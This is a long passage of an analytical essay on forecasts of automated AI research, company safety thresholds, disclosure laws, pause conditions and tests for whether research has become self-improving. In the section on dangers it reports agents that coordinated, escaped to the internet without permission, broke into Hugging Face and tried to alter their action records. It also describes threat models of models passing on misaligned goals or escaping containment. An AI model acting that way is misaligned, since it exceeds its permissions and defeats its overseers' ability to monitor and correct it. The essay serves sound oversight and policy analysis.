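The time-horizon score had a different weakness, because a forecast can be accurate on METR's tests and still badly overestimate what AI does at work. In February, METR's measurements were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model. But Naam calculated that, by autumn, the scenario's horizons were over 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work, and that the gap was growing.

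### Spring and summer: the dates come forward

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's revised measurements and newly tested models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his opinion of how good an automated coder has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which would bring the date forward by about six months with steady four-month doublings.

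For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date, one from company revenue and one from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers code with AI. They preferred coding uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon is enough. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extended the amount above 1:

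uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the current uplift and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The forecast date depends a lot on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. If the uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value given METR's trial with developers, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey, the date would be September 2027.

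Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Their forecasts also differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder ended in April 2030, and Lifland's in October 2070.

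### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They now define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

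METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. They inferred from it an AI-driven pace of 1.7, which they consider five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. A simpler comparison puts it roughly on schedule. That pace corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so it would be about 2.4 in late 2026.

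They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capabilities-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
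| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
| The team's full model, keeping only runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model's date is earlier partly because it includes further speedup from automation, which the first four methods leave out. The date is later if the runs must also match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026, because runs that match only the November figure usually show AI's contribution growing faster than that.

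### What the extrapolations assume

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its new, faster pace. Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve on data from 2023 onwards. On three of its four measures, two separate straight lines predicted unseen results best, and the change in slope seemed to come from reasoning models. This fits a single speedup better than constant acceleration. A single speedup is enough for the straight-line method, but not for a forecast that progress will keep accelerating.

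The method also assumes that research taste improves in step with the capabilities that benchmarks measure. The team expresses taste in standard deviations among human researchers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI gains three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Lifland estimates 2.3. An AI that matches the median researcher must gain about three to match the best of 740 researchers. At twice the 2025 pace, that takes six months on Kokotajlo's estimate and eight on Lifland's. If AI gained only one standard deviation per year of 2025-pace progress, it would take 18 months. Lifland had raised his estimate because of early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI on tasks that a computer can check. The forecast therefore depends on whether better taste on such tasks carries over to choosing open research questions.

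Exponential extrapolation from self-reports can still give the correct doubling time if staff exaggerate by a constant factor. If they always report twice the true gain, the forecast is only one doubling time too early. The method fails if the exaggeration grows, which may happen as people forget how long their work used to take. The figures on automation levels have no trend to extend for the highest level, which matters most, because none of Anthropic's work was fully autonomous in August 2026.

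Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the result was unlikely under their model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of under 4% that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

A result this unlikely may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the 4% was right, and that METR would report a speedup this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speedup is real would then be 25% after the report. If the 10% were 2% instead, the chance would be a little over 60%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on METR's reliability, which outsiders can't judge well because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration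 to AI. METR also said that it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3. The February 2027 date assumes that METR's estimate of 1.7 is correct, so it adds no support for that estimate.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) first endorses METR's findings, then argues for a smaller speedup from AI. Tadepalli calculates that doubling Anthropic's compute for experiments relative to its old trend would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He also doubts the large uplifts that staff report, since if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

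That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two figures have different baselines. OpenAI asked about newer models relative to GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 measures the gain over a model that was already useful, while an uplift of seven compares AI with no AI. Tadepalli's argument about compute for experiments is stronger because it doesn't rely on assumptions about how people answer surveys, but only Anthropic's figures could confirm it.

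### Other forecasters

Researchers' views were already divided before the evidence of 2026. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that completes whole research projects, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably overstates how worried the field was, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had sought out some of them for their work on self-improvement.

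In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and got a forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He warned that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would soon fade, still expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that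 fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Both said that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers changed his mind. He still thinks current models are poor at learning on the job, and in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he rejects the idea that today's systems could already automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other jobs.

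Research taste may be easier for AI to learn in some respects than in others. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides it into two skills. The first is predicting which gains in small experiments will hold up in large ones. AI can learn this from full-size runs, which eventually show clearly whether a prediction was right. The second is judging whether a higher score means a better model in practice, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project's model treats taste as a single skill. When ronbodkin lets the second skill improve at one-sixth the speed of the first, the date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything moves from June 2027 to February 2029. The one-sixth figure is a guess, but METR has also found that AI does worse on work that computers can't grade.

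Tadepalli disagrees most about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. Other fields may require data that AI can gather only by working in them, and METR's report covers only AI research. Anyone who already expected a lack of such data to delay superintelligence has no reason to change their mind because of the report. Lifland and colleagues think this step mostly requires more AI research, so in their view anything that speeds up that research brings both milestones closer.

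Past errors don't clearly favour either side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI 2027 also expected progress too early, and one of the quantities that fell well behind its schedule was how much AI speeds up research, which the November forecast depends on.

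## Which thresholds have companies set, and what follows from crossing them?

Companies have to decide how careful to be without knowing which of these forecasts is right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy promising extra precautions if automated AI research reaches certain thresholds. On 10 November 2026, the day Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold.

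### What the thresholds guard against

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers of an intelligence explosion, one of which is that capabilities would grow faster than society can respond. Defence might keep up in computer security, where attackers and defenders both work at the speed of software, but probably not in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. A model that can help design a virus might also arrive before anyone knows how to prevent its misuse.

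Another danger is the loss of human oversight. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice problems, and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A model with the wrong goals could then pass them on to its successor, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, or escape the systems meant to contain it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which it had given computer-security tests to complete separately, had coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. In a closed loop, agents like these would also be building the next model. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of current models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

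The last danger is the concentration of power. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to strike first. Seizing power within a country requires the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, but it would require fewer if AI did their jobs.

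AI could also speed up AI safety work, and Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models gave some early evidence of this. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in the rest, which would give society more time. How much AI helps with safety probably depends on how far a computer can check the answers, since agents do best on tasks that can be checked this way. Whether a model has hidden goals is one of the hardest things to check.

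### Testing ability or effect

The table includes thresholds for what AI can do and for how much it has changed the pace of research. The Anthropic rows follow version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy's web page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), still lists that version as current. The other rows paraphrase OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

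| Company and level | What would cross it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on staff |
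| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Either |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Ability |

A threshold based on a model's ability can give early warning, because a company can test the model before putting it to work. But the test needs tasks about as hard as the research itself. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Measuring the effect on research avoids this problem, but the effect may become clear only after AI has been doing the work for months, and it may have other causes.

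Some levels are also much higher than others. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving a researcher an assistant as good as a mid-career engineer, which would perhaps double what the researcher gets done. The 2.5-fold uplift that Kwa estimates at Anthropic would therefore probably reach it. OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly a fivefold pace, well above the threefold speedup that METR said wouldn't surprise it at Anthropic.

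OpenAI promises stronger security at the High level. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for better protection against theft of the model, and for a safety review before large-scale use, even if the model stays inside Google. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the precautions are adequate. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027.

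### What counts as doubling

Anthropic's acceleration test has two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). If training compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, a gain that normally takes three. In AI 2027's terms, that rate of algorithmic progress is a progress multiplier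 of 3.

Anthropic has revised this test twice since February 2026. The first version was met if AI could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. The distinction matters because, by most estimates, productivity would have to much more than double for overall progress to double.

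In July, Anthropic decided that a constant or falling pace of progress wouldn't cross its threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the fourth rung of the ladder in the first section. It admits that this has been hard to define.

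The July version deals better with the danger of rapid change than with the loss of oversight. If AI did nearly all the research at a steady pace, society would have as much time to respond as before, but people might still lose track of how the company builds its models. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models that could manipulate the training of their successors. The full-substitution test would also apply if AI could replace everyone, but a company might need a few people for essential tasks long after they had stopped understanding the rest of the work.

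Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that has no such threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions.

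### What Anthropic has to do

Anthropic's old policy was to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues similarly in the new policy that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

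Anthropic now promises a programme of safety work at this threshold:

- It will pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April.
- It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.
- It will systematically assess Claude's behaviour, including by examining the model's internal workings.
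- Its own testers must become better at getting round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try.
- It will publish its progress on all this, and at least one independent expert will review what it publishes.

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider, even its own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. AI might have produced much of the evidence by then, so the developer would have to consider whether the AI had tampered with it. Anthropic says that whether it can commit to meeting this standard depends on what its competitors do.

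Anthropic has committed to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained this risk. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The policy therefore requires no delay if even one close rival is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic can't tell, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

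Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Both bodies must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' AI.

These decision-makers have a strong commercial reason to go ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's October share prospectus to mean that a closed loop is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without one.

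### From low risk to a threshold met

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its February report, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed after seeing later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

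In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research was improving faster. Anthropic also had a model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos. It didn't plan to release the model, but it wasn't slowing development in general.

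The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a month before publication. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The trust could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't, and Mowshowitz recommended that it at least request one next time.

METR reviewed the report. Its findings that catastrophic risk is low and that an early-warning threshold has plausibly been crossed are compatible, because such a threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the risk becomes high.

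The conditions of METR's reviews changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its November review of automated research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Anthropic's redactions to the accompanying assessment left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

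In the first week of November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra used METR's findings to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card (a safety document) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes both documents and points out that both claims can be true. The system card concerns a single model, while Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

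The announcement is therefore only limited evidence that the pace has doubled, because Anthropic can meet the test by expecting it to double. Cotra's argument also has a gap. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires double the fastest pace that the company had sustained without much help from AI. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace before that period, it would need to more than double METR's baseline to meet the test. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and a speedup of 1.3 would fall well short. The condition about causes is much easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation.

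The difference between the company and its models could also affect when precautions begin. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 to be past the threshold, so read literally, the policy doesn't require a review until there is a stronger model. The next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The commitment to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead applies sooner, because it also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop".

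### What the law requires companies to disclose

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and companies that aren't selling shares to the public have no prospectus to update. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure. They apply this criticism to the laws of California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

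California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law doesn't require figures on how much research AI does or how fast models are improving. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. Neither law treats faster research as an incident in itself.

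Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation and progress to governments and outside auditors. These would include how a company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model internally and who oversees it.

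Governments could go further and require an outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally, since the model may begin work on its successor long before release. A rule that applied only at release would not cover Anthropic's Model 2. Governments could also place inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse badly designed powers, for example by slowing research everywhere except at a company it favoured.

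### Conditions for a pause

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This would require several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its prospectus that the only part of this plan it would carry out alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

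Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. Anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can check each other's compliance, but such arrangements took decades to build, and the company doubts that AI developers have that long.

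Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Its own threshold would make a poor trigger because rival companies and governments could easily dispute any claim that the pace had doubled, since METR couldn't determine the speedup precisely even with months of access to internal records. Inspectors could more easily check a limit on computing power, such as Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap for capabilities research, though they would still have to tell different kinds of research apart. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

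Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but argues that this would achieve much less because it would change which company was in front without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. This argument is reasonable if rivals are close behind and would carry on regardless, but much weaker if a company has a substantial lead, since it could use some of that lead to work on safety and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this point in its policy, which requires a delay when the company is clearly in front.

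## What evidence would show that the loop has closed?

Acceleration and closure need different evidence, because a company could double its pace, as Anthropic's threshold requires, without closing the loop, or close the loop without getting faster. The five tests in the table below would cover both. The last column gives the rung of the ladder in the first section that each test bears on.

| Test | Question | Rung |
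|---|---|---|
| Pace | Do capabilities improve faster than before AI helped, on measures nobody tuned for? | None alone, but the fourth requires it |
| Attribution | Does the gain remain after removing growth in compute, staff and data? | First and second |
| Compounding | Does each new model raise the pace again, with other inputs held fixed? | Fourth |
| Substitution | Would the pace survive without the human researchers? | Third |
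| Breadth | Does the gain extend to open-ended work? | Third, because a closed loop has to include such work |

### Pace

A capabilities index gives a rate of improvement, but developers know which benchmarks are in it. The rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, the same models could show faster progress on one index and not on the other. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by writing new tests, keeping them secret and running old and new models on them.

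Another measure is how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed score. This is one of 14 indicators that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. It can mislead too, because the compute needed to score 50% might keep falling while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

The comparison period has to be fixed in advance, or an analyst can always find a few fast months. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would scale up three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even with this definition, some participants seem to have understood the question differently. Two years is also a long time to wait, because at triple the old pace, six years' worth of ordinary progress would happen before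 anyone could confirm the result.

### Attribution

If progress has sped up, the next step is to work out how much of the increase people and chips would have produced anyway. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending:

growth in research effort = staff share × growth in staff + chip share × growth in chips

Suppose staff and chips each take half of a company's research budget. At first, staff double once a year and chips double twice, so research effort doubles 1.5 times a year. Later, staff double 1.5 times a year and chips three times, so research effort doubles 2.25 times a year, which is 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms then improve twice as fast as before, the faster growth in staff and chips accounts for a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5) for AI and everything else.

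The weak point is "everything else", which includes better data and any new training method that people thought of themselves. There are hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues add that the method works when growth is steady, but they don't expect it to hold if self-improvement starts to change the rate of progress, which is when people would most want to use it.

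An analyst also has to count the chips used for experiments, which METR's finding about Anthropic's training compute didn't cover. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to final training runs.

### Compounding

Comparing two periods can show that the pace has doubled, but detecting compounding takes at least three, because the pace must keep rising from one model to the next. The later increases must also come from better AI.

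In the most direct test, a company would give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same staffing, chips and starting code, and repeat the trial with each new model. This applies the swap test from the first section to a whole research organisation. Because every team would have a capable model, it also avoids a problem METR had in its trials, which is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. The company would have to measure results rather than hours, since METR found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once.

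These trials would show whether better AI raises research output at the company's current size, but not whether a shortage of chips would stop the gains later. To test that, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. They admit that this is expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. A company could also take the less expensive step of asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

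The size of the change matters in such an experiment. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and a team gets twice the labour with the same chips. By the earlier formula for chips and labour, its research effort rises by 33% if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2. A noisy trial couldn't distinguish between these values of σ, although they imply very different futures. With ten times the labour, the results are much further apart, and research effort rises to between 1.8 and 4.3 times its original level, as calculated earlier. Managers' guesses about twice the staff are therefore of limited use. Besides its cost, AI labour has the advantage of making the larger trial more practical, since few companies could give a team ten times as many people for a few months. The chips that run the AI workers would have to count as part of the labour.

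Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. But checking this at the largest scale takes enough compute to train a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

### Two companies with a doubled pace

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, release models that each score the same number of index points higher than the last. Before AI helped with development, each improvement took 12 months. Both companies now report that it takes six.

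Alder's gain came from coding tools that cut programming time to almost nothing. Its researchers now spend their days waiting for experiments to finish, and a better model doesn't make those any shorter. At Birch, each new model also chooses better experiments, which raises the pace of research by another 15%. Both companies keep adding staff and chips at their old rates. At Alder, these additions only offset the growing difficulty of research. Birch's 15% is the gain left after accounting for the extra difficulty that faster progress brings.

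| Model | Alder, months taken | Alder, pace | Birch, months taken | Birch, pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

When the companies announce their doubled pace, after model 1, no one could tell them apart from the figures. Suppose each reading of the pace could be wrong by 15% in either direction. Alder's true pace is then between 1.7 and 2.3 throughout. Birch's is between 2.0 and 2.6 for model 2 and between 2.2 and 3.0 for model 3, so the ranges still overlap. They first separate at model 4, where Birch's range starts at about 2.6, almost 20 months after Birch began work on model 1. A line fitted through all of Birch's readings might reveal the rise one model earlier.

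Real measurements are less precise. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, is 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the readings for Alder and Birch were proportionally as uncertain, their ranges would overlap until model 6.

A controlled trial would be much quicker. As soon as model 1 is ready, each company gives it to half of its research teams and leaves the rest with the older model. Both halves make equal progress at Alder, but at Birch the teams with model 1 make at least 15% more than the others. A trial accurate to within seven percentage points would distinguish the companies while they were still building model 2. Because one trial shows only one gain, Birch would have to repeat it with models 2 and 3 before anyone could say that its gains were compounding.

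### Substitution

To find out whether research still needs people, a company could give the same problems and chips to teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do no better than the AI systems alone, the people have stopped adding anything. If the AI systems alone make 40% as much progress as the mixed teams, the company could close the loop, but its research would slow by more than half. It would then be on the third rung despite failing the substitution test as worded above.

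The meaning of the result depends on what the people in the mixed teams do. If they mostly review the AI's work, a better result from these teams means that human oversight still improves that work. If people and AI work on separate tasks, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of oversight.

Short trials make AI look more independent than it is, because people have usually chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. A convincing trial would let the AI systems pick their own research problems and would last until they had trained a successor at least as good at research as they were.

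Few companies would run a trial that large just to answer the question, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest indirect signs. A company could list the actions its AI systems may take without approval, such as starting a large training run. It could attach a short survey to every major decision, asking whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation that people adopted. Software could also record how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI's work.

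Researchers are easier to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether the loop has closed. While AI still needs people for a few essential tasks, those people become more valuable, so a company close to closing the loop might still be hiring. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do from research it actually does, because slow adoption or regulation might keep people in jobs that AI could take over at the same cost.

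The share of work that is automated also becomes a poor measure of speedup as it nears 100%. If people still do the last 2% of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 50 times. Automating that 2% would remove the limit but raise the measured share only from 98% to 100%.

### Breadth

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, shows how outsiders could compare different kinds of work. It gathers public records of discoveries up to August 2026 and looks for a change of slope around the start of that year.

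Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online each month rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't measure their worth. Seven records of algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware.

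The algorithm records are the closest of the three to AI research, so a bend in their trend would be better evidence of self-improvement than a wave of security flaws. METR points out that people may simply have spent much more on looking for flaws, but also that AI companies may be keeping their own algorithmic discoveries secret.

All three kinds of discovery have answers that are fairly easy to check, so even a sharp rise in all of them wouldn't show a gain in open-ended research. To show that, experts would have to grade whole pieces of work without knowing who did them. Even in programming, expert judgments can differ greatly from the results of automatic checks. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in a version of SWE-bench. The experts who graded papers for Kirgis and colleagues knew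 that an AI had written them, and a larger trial could correct this by mixing in papers by people. The trial would have to use new research questions for each generation of models, because a published answer could end up in the next model's training data.

### What only the companies can supply

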